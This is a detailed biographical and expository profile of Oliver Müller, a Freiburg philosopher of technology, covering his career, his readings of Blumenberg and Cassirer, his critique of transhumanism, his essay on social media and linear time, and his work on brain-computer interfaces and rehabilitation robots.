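# Oliver Müller, philosopher of technology at the University of Freiburg: career, collaborators and main publications

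## Who is Oliver Müller, and what posts has he held?

Oliver Müller (also spelled Mueller) is a German philosopher at the University of Freiburg. He works on the philosophy of technology, philosophical anthropology and ethics. *Prof. Dr. Oliver Müller*, his fellow profile at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS), the university's institute for interdisciplinary research groups and fellows, lists these three fields, as does the page of the same title at livMatS, a Freiburg research network on new materials. He came to Freiburg after his doctorate in 2005, worked first in medical ethics, and later became a professor in the Department of Philosophy.

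Philosophical anthropology is the branch of philosophy that studies what human beings are and how they understand themselves. Its questions include whether making tools is essential to being human and whether people see themselves differently when their tools change. The field also bears on ethics, since many arguments about what medicine may do to people depend on a view of what people are. *Prof. Dr. Oliver Müller*, an entry in the University of Freiburg's directory of experts, lists several authors for Müller's work on anthropology and culture, including Ernst Cassirer, who described human beings as makers of symbols, and Hans Blumenberg, who wrote on myth, metaphor and technology.

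Phenomenology, his other main resource, is the study of how things appear in lived experience. A phenomenologist writing about a walking stick starts with what the walker notices, usually the ground at the far end, rather than the stick's weight or material. Edmund Husserl founded the approach, and Martin Heidegger succeeded him in his Freiburg chair. In *Husserl und Heidegger bleiben in Freiburg* (2015), a press release on filling a philosophy chair, the University of Freiburg promised to remain a place of research on both and pointed to its Husserl Archive, which dates from 1950. According to FRIAS, Müller wants to use phenomenology and hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation) to build a framework for understanding how modern technology shapes thinking, feeling and acting.

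Several other philosophers share Oliver Müller's surname. Vincent C. Müller, at Erlangen-Nuremberg, also writes on AI and is probably the easiest to confuse with him. Olaf L. Müller works in Berlin, where Oliver Müller took his doctorate. Enrico Müller, a Nietzsche scholar, is also at Freiburg, and HFPO's *Enrico Müller, Ph.D* describes him as a research group leader at the university.

### From Berlin to medical ethics in Freiburg

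Müller studied philosophy and modern German literature in Heidelberg, Hamburg and Venice and at the Humboldt University of Berlin, where he received his doctorate in 2005. The University of Freiburg's announcement of his professorship, *Heisenberg Professorship for Oliver Müller* (2017), is the source for these details and the fullest short account of his career up to that year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
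| 2005 | Doctorate at the Humboldt University of Berlin, then the move to Freiburg |
| October 2007 | MTZ prize for bioethics |
| 2012 | Habilitation at Freiburg |
| October 2012 | Wetzstein prize for philosophy |
| 2013 | Begins to lead two subprojects in BrainLinks-BrainTools |
| 2014 | Adds a junior research group there; publishes his habilitation thesis |
| July 2017 | The university announces his Heisenberg professorship |
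| March 2019 to December 2021 | Internal Senior Fellow at FRIAS |

In its 2017 announcement, the university wrote only that Müller "switched" to Freiburg after his doctorate, without naming a department. *Die Nachwuchs-Förderpreise der Albert-Ludwigs-Universität* (2007), a University of Freiburg brochure on that year's prizes for young researchers, places him at the Institute for Ethics and History of Medicine. He was working there by October 2007, but these documents don't give his exact starting date or job title. According to SYNENERGENE, a European network on synthetic biology, the institute belongs to both the university and the university hospital, and it brings philosophical and ethical expertise to medicine, biotechnology and neuroscience.

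The Institute for Ethics and History of Medicine lists Müller as working with its professor Giovanni Maio and his colleague Joachim Boldt on an expert report about synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, and on a longer project about its ethics. He and Maio also led a project on neuroethics and neurotechnology within a Freiburg and Tübingen research programme on the "hybrid brain". He helped to run two projects that combined theatre with science, one on the mechanisation of human reproduction and another, involving Freiburg schoolchildren, on optimising the human brain. He was therefore interested in machines connected to brains before he held a philosophy chair.

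Neither the 2017 announcement nor the FRIAS profile lists a post or visiting appointment outside the University of Freiburg after 2005, and Müller's FRIAS fellowship was an internal one. Both biographies are short and might omit a guest semester, but they would be less likely to omit a longer post at another university.

### Two prizes and the habilitation

The university gave Müller its MTZ prize for bioethics on 24 October 2007, the prize's first year, and he was the only recipient that year. A private foundation funded the prize, which was worth 2,500 euros. It is for early-career scholars (University of Freiburg, *Förderpreis für Bioethik*, 2013), so it is more a sign of promise than of standing in the field. Philipp Kellmeyer, with whom Müller later wrote on robots, received it in 2017 (University of Freiburg, *Dr Kellmeyer awarded 2017 Bioethics Award*, 2017).

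The winning essay is a good example of philosophical anthropology at work in ethics. Its title translates as "The human being and its stance towards its own nature", and its subject is an argument that turns up constantly in bioethics: that some new technique is wrong because it goes against human nature. In the summary University of Freiburg printed, Müller grants that the phrase is usually unclear, but he also thinks that the debate cannot do without it. He therefore sets himself two tasks. He first identifies the typical conceptual mistakes in appeals to human nature. He then sketches a "transcendental-anthropological" model, drawn from Immanuel Kant and from Cassirer, that could support a better use of the idea. ("Transcendental", in Kant's vocabulary, refers to the conditions that make experience possible, so a model of this kind would presumably look for human nature there and not in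 a list of biological traits.)

As test cases, he examines Jürgen Habermas's "species ethics", which holds that genetic intervention could damage the way human beings understand themselves as a species, and enhancement, the use of medical means to improve people who are not ill. Müller concludes that the concept of human nature is open to short-sighted readings and ideological misuse, but should not be given up for that reason. The summary shows that he opposed both those who derive moral rules directly from biology and those who would drop the concept, but it is too brief to show whether the model could settle a disputed case, such as a particular form of enhancement.

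In 2012 Müller completed his habilitation, the German post-doctoral qualification that traditionally opens the way to a professorship. It is usually based on a second major thesis, larger than the dissertation. He submitted his at Freiburg, according to the German text of the university's announcement, *Heisenberg-Professur für Oliver Müller* (2017), and it was published in 2014 as *Selbst, Welt und Technik* ("Self, World and Technology"). A scholar who has a habilitation and the right to teach, but no professorship, is a Privatdozent ("PD"), an academic title that the English version of the announcement translates as "private lecturer". The medical ethics institute's project list gives his title as "Dr." on the earlier neurotechnology project and "PD Dr." on the two he led in BrainLinks-BrainTools, Freiburg's research network on devices that link brains and machines.

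Müller received his second prize, the Wetzstein prize for philosophy, on 24 October 2012. It was worth 2,000 euros and honoured a study of people's technical relation to themselves and to the world, according to the University of Freiburg's brochure *Die Nachwuchsförderpreise 2012* (2012). The study was very likely his habilitation thesis. The brochure does not call it a thesis, but the year and subject fit, and the title of the later book uses the same key words. Thomas Bader, a Freiburg bookseller, donated the prize, and the Faculty of Philosophy awarded it, according to the University of Freiburg's *Eröffnung des Akademischen Jahres 2012/13* (2012).

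The 2012 brochure lists the Department of Philosophy as Müller's institution but gives an e-mail address at the medical ethics institute. The projects he began to lead in 2013 also appear on that institute's list. By July 2017 his contact address was the Department of Philosophy together with BrainLinks-BrainTools. He seems to have moved gradually from the medical ethics institute to the Department of Philosophy, with ties to both for some years.

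### The Heisenberg professorship

The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of academic research, runs the Heisenberg programme for researchers who already meet all the requirements for a permanent professorship. The DFG prints the programme's conditions with individual awards, for example in its record of another philosopher's grant, *The Time of Your Life*. Recipients use the money to prepare for a leading position while they pursue further research, which they need not organise as a project. The DFG therefore asks for no published abstract or final report, and its database does not show what Müller proposed to do or what came of it.

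This support can take the form of a Heisenberg professorship, among others. The DFG had already approved Müller's professorship when the university senate agreed to set up the post, and the University of Freiburg announced the decision on 27 July 2017. The post was to add two new subjects to the Department of Philosophy, the philosophy of technology and philosophical anthropology. Müller was to study how modern technology has changed individuals and societies and their understanding of reality and nature. He was also to develop ways of interpreting the technical world and examine what a critique of technology can and cannot achieve. The university also wanted the post to connect philosophy with the natural sciences, engineering, medicine, law and the social sciences.

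The DFG's funding was limited to five years. Heidelberg University's *Heisenberg Professorship for Heidelberg Psychologist* (2018) describes a post of the same length that also established a new research field. What would happen after Müller's funding ended depended on an interim evaluation, and the two versions of the Freiburg announcement describe this slightly differently. In the English version, a positive evaluation brings a "potential extension" to a tenured professorship. The German version ties a positive evaluation to his transfer to a permanent professorship in the department. The German wording is closer to a promise, and it deserves more weight because it is the original. On that reading, his transfer depended on the evaluation, not on whether the university would have a post to offer.

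*Professor Dr. Oliver Müller*, the DFG's database entry on him, lists three Heisenberg awards, more than the announcement suggests: a fellowship and a professorship, both titled "Philosophy", and a grant for "contemporary philosophy and philosophy of technology". The DFG marks all three as completed but gives no dates. The fellowship probably came first, since a scholar with a professorship would hardly need one, but this is a guess.

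The starting date of the professorship is also missing, but it can't have been much later than the beginning of 2019. Müller's FRIAS profile already lists him as "Heisenberg Professor", and it must date from around the start of his fellowship in March 2019, because it lists a 2018 handbook as "forthcoming" and mentions "future FRIAS fellows". Five years of funding would end in early 2024 at the latest, unless the third award extended it.

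He has stayed on past that point. The University of Freiburg's *Niklas Bauer, M.A*, the department's page for an assistant at his chair, lists teaching up to the winter semester of 2024/25. The University of Oldenburg's *Biographical data* names a professor Oliver Müller as third reviewer of a Freiburg doctorate in sociology in 2024. The DFG's entry is stronger evidence, since it lists him as a professor in Freiburg's Department of Philosophy after all his Heisenberg awards had ended. The evaluation probably went well and the post became permanent, but neither the university nor the DFG states this in the documents cited here, and the date of any such change remains unclear.

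The department's English name for the post is the Chair in Philosophy with a Focus on Contemporary Philosophy and Technology. The 2017 plan included both technology and philosophical anthropology, but contemporary philosophy has replaced anthropology in the title. The new pairing matches the subject of the third Heisenberg award almost word for word. Müller has not necessarily dropped anthropology, which both FRIAS and livMatS still list among his fields.

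Müller has also had roles in two Clusters of Excellence, which are large interdisciplinary networks funded through Germany's national competition for universities. He was a principal investigator in BrainLinks-BrainTools and is a Responsible Investigator in livMatS. The University of Freiburg connects him with the Bernstein Center Freiburg, which does neuroscience, and with the Centre for Security and Society. It also lists him as a member of the FRIAS group on responsible AI and a participant in ReScaLe, a robotics project that runs from 2022 to 2028. He founded and heads Nexus Experiments, a platform for public events that bring together science and art, which continues in another form the work he began with theatre projects at the medical ethics institute.

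## What does he say technology does to human self-understanding?

Müller holds that people who build devices to change the world also change how they understand themselves. They begin to measure themselves against their machines and adapt their habits to them. He reached this view through a book on another philosopher, and much of his vocabulary still comes from it.

### What he took from Blumenberg

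Müller's first book, *Sorge um die Vernunft* ("Care for Reason", 2005), is his doctoral thesis, a study of Hans Blumenberg's phenomenological anthropology. The German National Library dates the thesis to 2003, two years before he received the doctorate. German universities often let candidates call themselves doctor only once the thesis is in print, which would explain the gap.

Some critics doubted that a philosophy lay behind Blumenberg's long histories of ideas. Müller quotes Monika Betzler's complaint that Blumenberg had earned his merits as a historian of ideas without finding firm ground as a philosopher. Müller replies that Blumenberg's philosophy is based on a view of the human being. On his reading, the historical studies are all about how people cope with themselves and with the world. Blumenberg had never published a book setting out this view, so Müller had to reconstruct it from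 his other work. A year later a long manuscript on the subject, *Beschreibung des Menschen* ("Description of the Human Being"), was published from Blumenberg's papers. It showed that he had been working on such an anthropology in the 1970s, which supports Müller's reading.

The plainest summary of the theory is much more recent. *Die epistemische Funktion anthropogenetischer Narrative bei Hans Blumenberg* (Müller 2023) begins with a scene that Blumenberg told several times. An ancestor of human beings leaves the shrinking rainforest and steps upright onto the savannah. It can now see further, but others can also see it more easily, so it has to take their view of it into account and learn to control how it looks to them. Blumenberg even derives self-knowledge from this, because a creature that can control how it looks will notice the difference between what it shows and what it is.

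Blumenberg also thinks that human beings survive by keeping an overpowering reality at a distance. A trap catches an animal after the hunter has gone home, and a concept likewise lets people deal with something absent. Myths, symbols and technology also create distance. None of this gives people a final reason for existing, so they still need consolation, which culture can supply only for a time.

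Müller's work on technology builds on two of Blumenberg's ideas. The first is that technology is one of the ways humans have always kept reality at a distance, so it can't be an alien power that broke into human life. (Blumenberg's interest in technology helped to move him away from Heidegger, who treated it as a chapter in the "history of being".) The second is that humans have no fixed essence they could look up, so they understand themselves through what they are not, by comparing themselves with God, animals and machines. New machines therefore give them something new to compare themselves with.

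Müller concedes that nobody can prove the savannah scene. He calls such passages "cryptonarratives" rather than thought experiments, because Blumenberg is describing roughly how things might have been, not an alternative to what happened. He thinks they convince because everyone knows what it is like to be looked at, and he borrows an Italian saying about things that are untrue but well invented. This is a fair defence of the scene as a description of experience, but it gives much less support to Blumenberg's claim that self-knowledge grew out of self-display. That claim is about the past and would need evidence from biology or prehistory.

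Müller has also continued to work on Blumenberg as an editor. In a review of Rüdiger Zill's biography of Blumenberg, Gerner announced a Blumenberg handbook by Zill and Müller for 2022.

### Homo faber and the wish to improve

Homo faber is the human being as maker. For most of history, makers worked on the nature around them, but genetic engineering and devices in the brain now let them work on themselves. Müller turned from interpreting Blumenberg to this change in *Zwischen Mensch und Maschine* ("Between Human and Machine"; Müller 2010). He used devices that connect to the brain as his example and hoped that the results would carry over to other technologies. He mainly asked whether a technical intervention in the brain also makes people's relation to themselves more technical.

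Müller worries that people may come to treat themselves as instruments or things, or turn themselves into cyborgs in their own minds ("self-cyborgisation" is his word), because they see themselves through technology and adapt to the perfection of technical processes. The book's subtitle refers to the fortune and misfortune of homo faber. Constant improvement brings both, because people who take a machine as their standard can always get better but will never be good enough.

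Müller thinks philosophers tend to miss this because of a double indifference. From a distance, technical progress looks unstoppable and one person's decisions look too small to be worth thinking about. Up close, the process is so anonymous that many ethicists reflect at length on the self without ever considering technology. He also criticizes applied ethics for working like a checklist, testing whether each new device is acceptable. By the time a device is tested, he thinks, technology has already changed the conditions under which people act and judge.

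Müller looked for a richer vocabulary in the 1950s, when Günther Anders, Hannah Arendt, Heidegger and Blumenberg all wrote on technology within a few years of one another. He suspects it was no accident that Max Frisch's novel *Homo faber* came out in 1957. He takes from Anders the idea of a "prognostic hermeneutics", the attempt to read devices as ancient seers read entrails, to learn what kind of people will live with them. Müller adds a backward-looking counterpart that preserves what people in other periods thought good and worth striving for.

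Müller rejects both machine-breaking and nostalgia. He writes that every age finds something that seems to have been better before, and that anyone who claims this must first have clear criteria for what is better. This applies to him too, because treating oneself as a thing is a fault only if there is a better way of relating to oneself, and as a critic of self-improvement he has to be able to say what it is. He faces the same difficulty in his later work.

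### *Selbst, Welt und Technik* and the critique of transhumanism

*Selbst, Welt und Technik* (2013 in the catalogue, 2014 according to FRIAS), Müller's published habilitation thesis, asks the question in its most general form. According to the publisher's summary, it examines how technological development has "constituted and altered" people's understanding of themselves and so their relation to the world. The word "constituted" implies that technology helped form this self-understanding from the start. The subtitle promises an anthropological, historical and ethical investigation. The summary links the three on the grounds that how people behave depends on deeper anthropological and ontological matters, roughly on what they take human beings and things to be. An ethics of technology would then have to begin with those views.

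Müller's approach draws partly on Marx and Cassirer. In a 2013 chapter listed by FRIAS, he follows Blumenberg's reading of a footnote in *Capital*. There Marx calls for a "critical history of technology" and remarks that technology reveals how people actively deal with nature, and with it the social relations and ideas that grow out of their way of life. Müller takes from Cassirer the point that homo faber shapes himself whenever he arranges the world by technical means. The subtitle of his 2018 essay on Cassirer, "Werkzeugdenken" ("tool thinking"), ascribes to Cassirer a theory of the "de-technicisation" of people's relation to themselves and the world. Müller apparently found in Cassirer both an account of technical thinking and a way out of it.

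In a short essay, *Zu einigen philosophischen Tiefenstrukturen des Transhumanismus*, Müller (2016) applies the method to a present-day opponent, transhumanism. Transhumanists want to use medicine, biotechnology and computing to carry human beings beyond their present limits. Müller looks for older ideas in their programme and says little about whether the techniques will work. He refers readers to *Selbst, Welt und Technik* for the idea he finds most striking, the logic by which homo faber ends up replacing himself.

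Müller finds it already in the second part of Goethe's *Faust*, where a scholar grows a tiny human being in a flask and looks forward to the day when a thinker will make a brain that thinks. The ideal scientist, Müller comments, would be one who had first produced himself. Nietzsche pictures the human being as a bridge, as laughable to the superhuman as the ape is to us. Müller then turns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines celebrating a 170th birthday in perfect strength and listening to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

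Müller is puzzled by this low opinion of ordinary experience and asks why Mozart should be a disappointment. In his view, Bostrom has applied the logic of product development to inner life. Amplifiers and loudspeakers improve from one model to the next, so by that logic listeners should improve too. This is the clearest example of Müller's general thesis, because a person takes the improvement of a device as the pattern for improving a life.

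He also compares transhumanism with Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism. Both hold that human beings are what they make of themselves, but for Sartre they do so through political and social action, whereas for transhumanists they do so by manufacture. Müller therefore finds transhumanism strikingly unpolitical, with a richer private experience as its goal. Sartre also thought that whoever chooses himself chooses an image of humanity for everyone. On Müller's reading, Bostrom chooses a being that does not yet exist and would no longer be human.

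Müller claims only that such descriptions can contribute to an ethical assessment, provided that "ethics" also includes examining how technical programmes favour some ways of living and marginalise others. A transhumanist could accept this whole history without changing their views, since an idea isn't false because it is old, and Müller offers no evidence that Bostrom had loudspeakers in mind. Grunwald, who writes on the same visions, criticises the reasoning behind them more directly. He objects that they rest on a contrast between flawed humans and flawless machines, which is reached by generalising from some people's failings to everyone. His main worry is still close to Müller's. He regards the replacement of humanity by machines as speculation and sees the real risk in people describing themselves in technical terms.

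### Being looked at

In "Being seen" (2017), Müller discusses the savannah again and draws moral conclusions from it. He argues that visibility affects how people understand themselves, how they relate to others and how far their existence is public. He draws on Blumenberg, Sartre, Arendt and Charles Taylor, and proposes two "basic rights", a right to be seen and a right to remain unseen.

The novels he discusses help explain why he wants both rights. The narrator of Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man* suffers because white Americans refuse to see him, while the employees in Dave Eggers's *The Circle* work for an internet company that watches them constantly. The same person may claim either right at different times, so some control over one's own visibility seems to need protection, and Blumenberg's first humans had to learn that control. Müller leaves aside the political struggle of minorities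 to become visible and the everyday competition for media attention. That keeps the essay to fundamentals, but it omits the cases in which a right to be seen would have to hold against other people's indifference or wish for privacy.

### The rule of the timeline

"Social media and suffering under the rule of the timeline" (title translated) is the fullest worked example of his approach. Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues (2021) published the open-access essay in *Konfigurationen der Zeitlichkeit*, a yearbook volume on technology and time.

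Müller starts in the nineteenth century. In the 1820s Goethe coined the word "veloziferisch", which combines the Latin for "fast" with Lucifer, to describe an age of railways, express mail and steamships. He complained that new means of communication were sweeping young people away in a whirlpool of time. A few decades later, Marx noticed the paradox that machines could give people free time, but under capitalism the time saved turns into more work.

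Müller turns next to the habit of treating time as a line of separate points that people can count, order and use. He expressly sets aside acceleration, which most writers on the subject discuss at this point. Acceleration presupposes this habit, and so does delay.

He then takes three different studies as clues that social media are connected with this kind of time. Media researchers in Mainz studied "Facebocrastination", students' use of Facebook to put off other tasks, and its effects on their well-being. The critic Marcus Gilroy-Ware compares scrolling to opening a fridge every ten minutes while knowing there is nothing new inside. Müller distrusts much of Gilroy-Ware's book, especially its tendency to treat users as sick, but he accepts the observation that each small stimulus creates the wish for the next, so no moment is ever fulfilled. The sociologist Judy Wajcman warns against blaming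 technology alone, because people and devices together produce the rhythms of life. Müller agrees with her but still wants to examine linear time in its own right. He says that these studies motivate his question but prove nothing.

Müller takes his description of linear time from Heidegger, who analysed what people do when they look at a clock. They are working out how much time they have for something, not taking an interest in the clock or in time as such, and they reckoned this way before there were clocks. This kind of time has four features: people can date events by it, they judge it right or wrong for a task, it comes in stretches such as a free hour, and they share it with others. Heidegger contrasts it with a more original time, in which a person's past and future belong to the present rather than lying before and after it on a line. He holds that people "fall" into clock time and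 lose sight of the other kind. Müller keeps the distinction between the two, but he is wary of the distrust of modernity in Heidegger's account and doesn't defend the claim about which time is more original.

Müller next draws on psychiatry. Viktor von Gebsattel described a patient, Ilse K., who could not stop thinking that time was passing. Dripping water enraged her because each drop meant that another second had gone, and she stopped her clocks and hid them. The philosopher Michael Theunissen saw in her case the collapse of an order that holds past, present and future together. When that order fails, the mere passing of one moment after another becomes obtrusive and dominates the person's experience. Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher, contrasts linear time with the cyclical time of the body and sees depression as a dark reflection of a society under constant pressure to keep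 up.

Fuchs thinks such cases can teach us about healthy people, because experiences at the margin show what is central to human life. Müller follows him, but warns against explanations that rely on a single cause. Drawing on these cases is reasonable if Müller only wants a vocabulary. Ilse K.'s case illustrates what it is like when succession is all that is left of time, but it isn't evidence that phones have a similar effect.

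Müller then returns to social media, which he argues hold users' attention in short bursts and prompt them to click, like, answer and comment every few minutes or even seconds. Users come to live in anticipation of the next stimulus. By adapting to this rhythm, they may lose other ways of experiencing time, and he calls this possible loss the "rule of the timeline". He is not calling users ill, and he rejects the idea that technology determines what people do. Nobody forces them to use these services. The devil in Goethe's word stands for temptation. People are now tempted by the promise of quick connection and contacts who are always available, and companies also push them to use the services.

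In the next essay in the same yearbook, Ludger Schwarte argues that networks have displaced the linear time of clocks. He says that old material stays available forever, computers calculate the future in advance, and the intensity of communication, not the clock, determines what counts as now. Friedrich and colleagues note in their introduction that he and Müller argue in opposite directions. Schwarte has a point about how platforms arrange their material, especially since many feeds rank posts by predicted interest and not by date. But Müller's claim is about how users move restlessly from one moment to the next, and a feed in no order at all could produce that just as well. Settling the question would require studying how heavy users experience their past and future, which none of Müller's three clues does.

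The earlier question about criteria also remains open. Müller calls adaptation to the timeline problematic because it crowds out "successful" experiences of time, but he says he will describe these only negatively, by pointing to what is missing. Heidegger, Theunissen and Fuchs offer quite different standards, and Müller doesn't choose between them. Fuchs's cyclical time depends on the rhythms of the body, while Heidegger's standard concerns how a person's existence forms a coherent whole. A person who spends the evening scrolling might fail to meet one of these standards but not the other.

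## What has he contributed on brain interfaces, robots and new materials?

Müller has done much of his work alongside the people who build the devices he writes about. His most developed contribution is a 2022 chapter with Boris Essmann on how connecting a machine directly to the brain affects human action.

### BrainLinks-BrainTools and the projects after it

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and uses it to control a machine such as a wheelchair or robotic arm. Engineers and neuroscientists in BrainLinks-BrainTools worked on such devices, and Müller had two subprojects there that ran until 2017, according to the University of Freiburg's *Ongoing and Completed Externally Funded Projects*. The university says that in the philosophical subproject, "Mechanized Brains", he wanted to use the concepts of embodiment and agency to work out what is new about devices in the brain,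 before looking for criteria precise enough for ethical guidelines. The other subproject, "Reaching Out", organised public events. His junior research group was also writing a "Neuro-Philo-Action Compendium", a manual to help philosophers and neuroscientists use words like "intention" and "control" in the same way.

The cluster later merged this group with Mechanized Brains into a project on hybridity, personhood and agency. BrainLinks-BrainTools' *HPA (Junior Research Group)* mentions interviews with Parkinson's patients undergoing deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current to the brain. The researchers also planned to study robots that share control of a task with a patient. The project used "hybridity" to mean the blending of living and technical material, and in the 2022 chapter Essmann and Müller apply the word to action.

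Müller has also co-edited three volumes in this area. Philosophie.ch's *Oliver Müller* lists *Das technisierte Gehirn* ("The Mechanised Brain", 2009), a volume on neurotechnology edited with Jens Clausen and Giovanni Maio. It also lists *Leben schaffen?* ("Creating Life?", 2012), on synthetic biology, edited with Joachim Boldt and Maio. The third is the handbook *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion* ("Human–Machine Interaction"), edited with Kevin Liggieri. FRIAS listed it as forthcoming in early 2019, so it probably came out that year.

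Scientists in livMatS (Living, Adaptive and Energy-autonomous Materials Systems) develop materials with some of the properties of living things. There, Müller studies what "system" means in different disciplines and how people judge such materials. In a 2021 text listed by livMatS, he, Philipp Höfele and Lore Hühn use the philosophy of nature of around 1800 to ask how lifelike technology changes the line between nature and technology. In 2025 he helped introduce a journal issue on the social implications of technologies modelled on living things.

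The ReScaLe project is about household robots that learn tasks such as setting a table by watching people do them. The Carl Zeiss Foundation gave it five million euros, according to BrainLinks-BrainTools' *Carl Zeiss Foundation funds Freiburg research project on learning assistance robots* (2021). Müller lists it among his projects, but the University of Freiburg's *ReScaLe* doesn't name him as a principal investigator. It assigns one of the nine work packages to Nexus Experiments, the platform he heads, so his part is probably public engagement and research on whether people accept such robots.

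Nexus Experiments grew out of Reaching Out. By March 2018 the team had put on almost 60 events with about 40 researchers and more than 30 artists, including a German-Israeli dance and science project and a comics workshop about the brain (University of Freiburg's *Neurotechnology, art and ethic*, 2018). In 2019 the team paired street artists with AI researchers to paint murals in the city centre. Müller told the university that artists who engage with scientists "bring new perspectives to the questions". He wanted the pictures in the street because more people would argue about them there than in a gallery (University of Freiburg's *Artificial Intelligence and Street Art*, 2019). When the platform opened its own lab in 2022, it also planned empirical research on assistance robots and medical AI (India Education Diary's *University of Freiburg*, 2022).

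### Trust in rehabilitation robots

In 2018 Müller published "Social robots in rehabilitation: A question of trust" with Philipp Kellmeyer, Ronit Feingold-Polak and Shelly Levy-Tzedek in *Science Robotics*, probably the best-known journal outside philosophy to carry his work. The paper is about socially assistive robots, which coach patients through exercises. One such robot congratulates a stroke patient for sorting coloured beakers correctly.

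*Robots as Tools and Partners in Rehabilitation* (2018), a University of Freiburg paper by four researchers, argues that rehabilitation robots need more than better engineering. Patients depend on a reliable relationship with their therapist, so a robot that takes over part of the therapist's job needs their trust too. Patients have to be able to predict what the robot will do, especially as robots become more independent. Patient and robot also need shared goals, so the robot must recognise what the patient is trying to do and why. Designers should fit the robot to each patient's limitations, because a patient who struggles to speak or move will soon get frustrated with a machine built for someone who doesn't.

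These demands can conflict. A robot that keeps adjusting to a patient becomes harder for the patient to predict. Patients may also trust an unreliable robot, so designers would need evidence that the robot is reliable as well as that patients feel at ease. Allison Langer and the same four researchers later reviewed the literature. *Trust in socially assistive robots* reports that researchers had studied trust in automation such as self-driving cars, but not in social robots for rehabilitation. The 2018 article is therefore best read as a well-reasoned list of things to test.

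### Capabilities as a standard

The chapter with Essmann came out of FUTUREBODY, a European project on neurotechnology and the body in which Müller led a subproject called "Cyberbilities" from 2018 to 2022. *AI-Supported Brain–Computer Interfaces and the Emergence of ‘Cyberbilities’* appeared in the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, with his name spelled "Mueller". Essmann and Mueller (2022) want a way to judge whether such devices make a person's life better or worse. Müller's criticism of self-improvement had lacked such a positive standard.

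They take one from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen asks what people are able to be and do. A "functioning" is something like being well nourished or taking the bus to work. A "capability" is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Money is a poor measure of capability, because two people on the same income differ in capability if one of them uses a wheelchair and the bus has steps. Nussbaum adds the idea of human dignity and a list of ten central capabilities that a just society must protect, including bodily health and control over one's environment.

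Essmann and Müller know the common criticisms that Sen is too individualistic and that Nussbaum assumes a fixed human essence, but they set both aside and borrow what they need. The second criticism matters for Müller because he follows Blumenberg in thinking that humans have no such essence. He and Essmann call their own list tentative and incomplete, which avoids the problem but doesn't solve it.

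They don't think the capabilities approach is enough by itself. It assumes a person who acts and then assesses what that person can achieve. A device in the brain may change how the person acts in the first place, and a simple count of benefits could leave out that change.

### Is a brain interface just a tool?

The usual view in philosophy and neuroscience is that a person acts when an intention causes a movement through a chain of events running from the brain down the spinal cord to the muscles. Paralysis breaks this chain, and a BCI bridges the gap by connecting the brain activity that goes with the intention to a robotic arm or a wheelchair. Essmann and Müller call this the "compensatory view" and treat the philosopher Walter Glannon as its representative.

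Glannon holds that BCIs "do not supplant, but supplement the agent's mental states". The user and the device share control, but the device only carries out what the user intends. He adds that users must experience the device as part of their own body. Otherwise, the arm's movements may not feel like their own and they may lose the sense of being in control.

Essmann and Müller argue that a BCI restructures the whole chain from intention to action, rather than simply detecting intentions as an electrocardiogram detects heartbeats. The electrodes pick up a small, noisy sample of brain activity. Over a long period of training, a machine-learning program learns which parts of this activity relate to the intended movement, while the user learns to produce activity that the program can use. Normally the whole central nervous system works together to produce a movement. With a BCI, a small area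 has to supply the signal, and the rest of the system rearranges itself around this new output.

The facts are sound, but they prove less than Essmann and Müller want. Learning the violin also reorganises the brain, and a violin is still a tool. Glannon's shared control already depends on mutual adaptation, as they acknowledge, so he could accept everything they say about training. Their stronger point is that the program learns too, revising its estimate of what the user wants, which a violin doesn't do. They also point out that "control" can include control over a movement, over how an action fits the situation, and over whether it makes sense given one's reasons. A BCI clearly shares control of movement, but whether it also affects the other kinds is an open question that Glannon's vocabulary makes easy to overlook.

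### Rammert's three dimensions

For a richer vocabulary they turn to the sociologist Werner Rammert, who developed a graded concept of agency with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. It divides action into three dimensions:

- **Intentional:** setting a goal and deliberating about it.
- **Regulative:** monitoring and steering the action as it goes on.
- **Effective:** bringing about the change in the world.

People usually hand over the effective part of an action first, to save time or get a better result, but they tend to hand over other parts too. A driver who uses a navigation system also gives up some control over the journey, because the program keeps recalculating the route from traffic data. When someone searches with Google, the program's ranking determines what counts as relevant. Even users' goals can change, since designers build devices for typical purposes and users adapt to them. Müller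 had long held a similar view of technology, but Rammert's scheme lets him say which part of an action has changed.

Rammert concludes that agency is often "distributed". In his example of a flight to Tenerife, the pilot flies the plane, but in a sense so do the co-pilot, the air traffic controllers, the airline that scheduled the flight and the autopilot, which does most of the flying. Essmann and Müller similarly describe a patient moving a robotic arm. The surgeons, the engineers, the hospital, the funding agencies and the program that interprets the brain signals all contribute to the movement.

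An idea this broad applies to almost everything people do. Every bus ride depends on other people's contributions, and a funding agency doesn't act when a patient lifts a cup. Essmann and Müller narrow the idea with their term "hybrid agency", which covers only action distributed between a person and a device connected directly to the brain. The direct connection matters to them because the device then interacts with the place where actions begin. They still think the wider network of people and institutions shapes hybrid agency, so the concept remains rather broad, but it does pick out a definite group of cases.

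### The five cyberbilities

Cyberbilities are "capabilities that originate from hybrid agency", meaning real opportunities for well-being that a person gains by acting together with such a device. If a paraplegic woman learns to steer her wheelchair with a BCI, steering is a skill, while the cyberbility is the opportunity it gives her, such as the chance to go to a wedding and see her friends. Essmann and Müller also cite a paralysed man who used a robotic arm to touch his girlfriend's hand for the first time in years, an act for which a description of the arm's movement would miss most of what mattered.

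Their list has five entries, from the individual to the political.

| Cyberbility | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and self-endorsement | Users experience what they do as willed and their own, not as driven or covertly directed |
| Embodiment and identity | Users can identify with actions they perform with the device, even if it doesn't feel like part of what they own |
| Understandability and life-world | Users know roughly where the device contributes, for example to planning a movement or only to carrying it out |
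| Social embeddedness and social experience | The device helps users meet people and express themselves; its effects on everyone's social life also count |
| Political engagement and participation | Users can vote, campaign, run for office and take part in their communities |

Some of these are opportunities, but others look more like design requirements. Understanding a device, for example, is a condition for using it well, not something the device enables a person to do. Essmann and Müller acknowledge this mix when they call the list a catalogue of "core claims and requirements".

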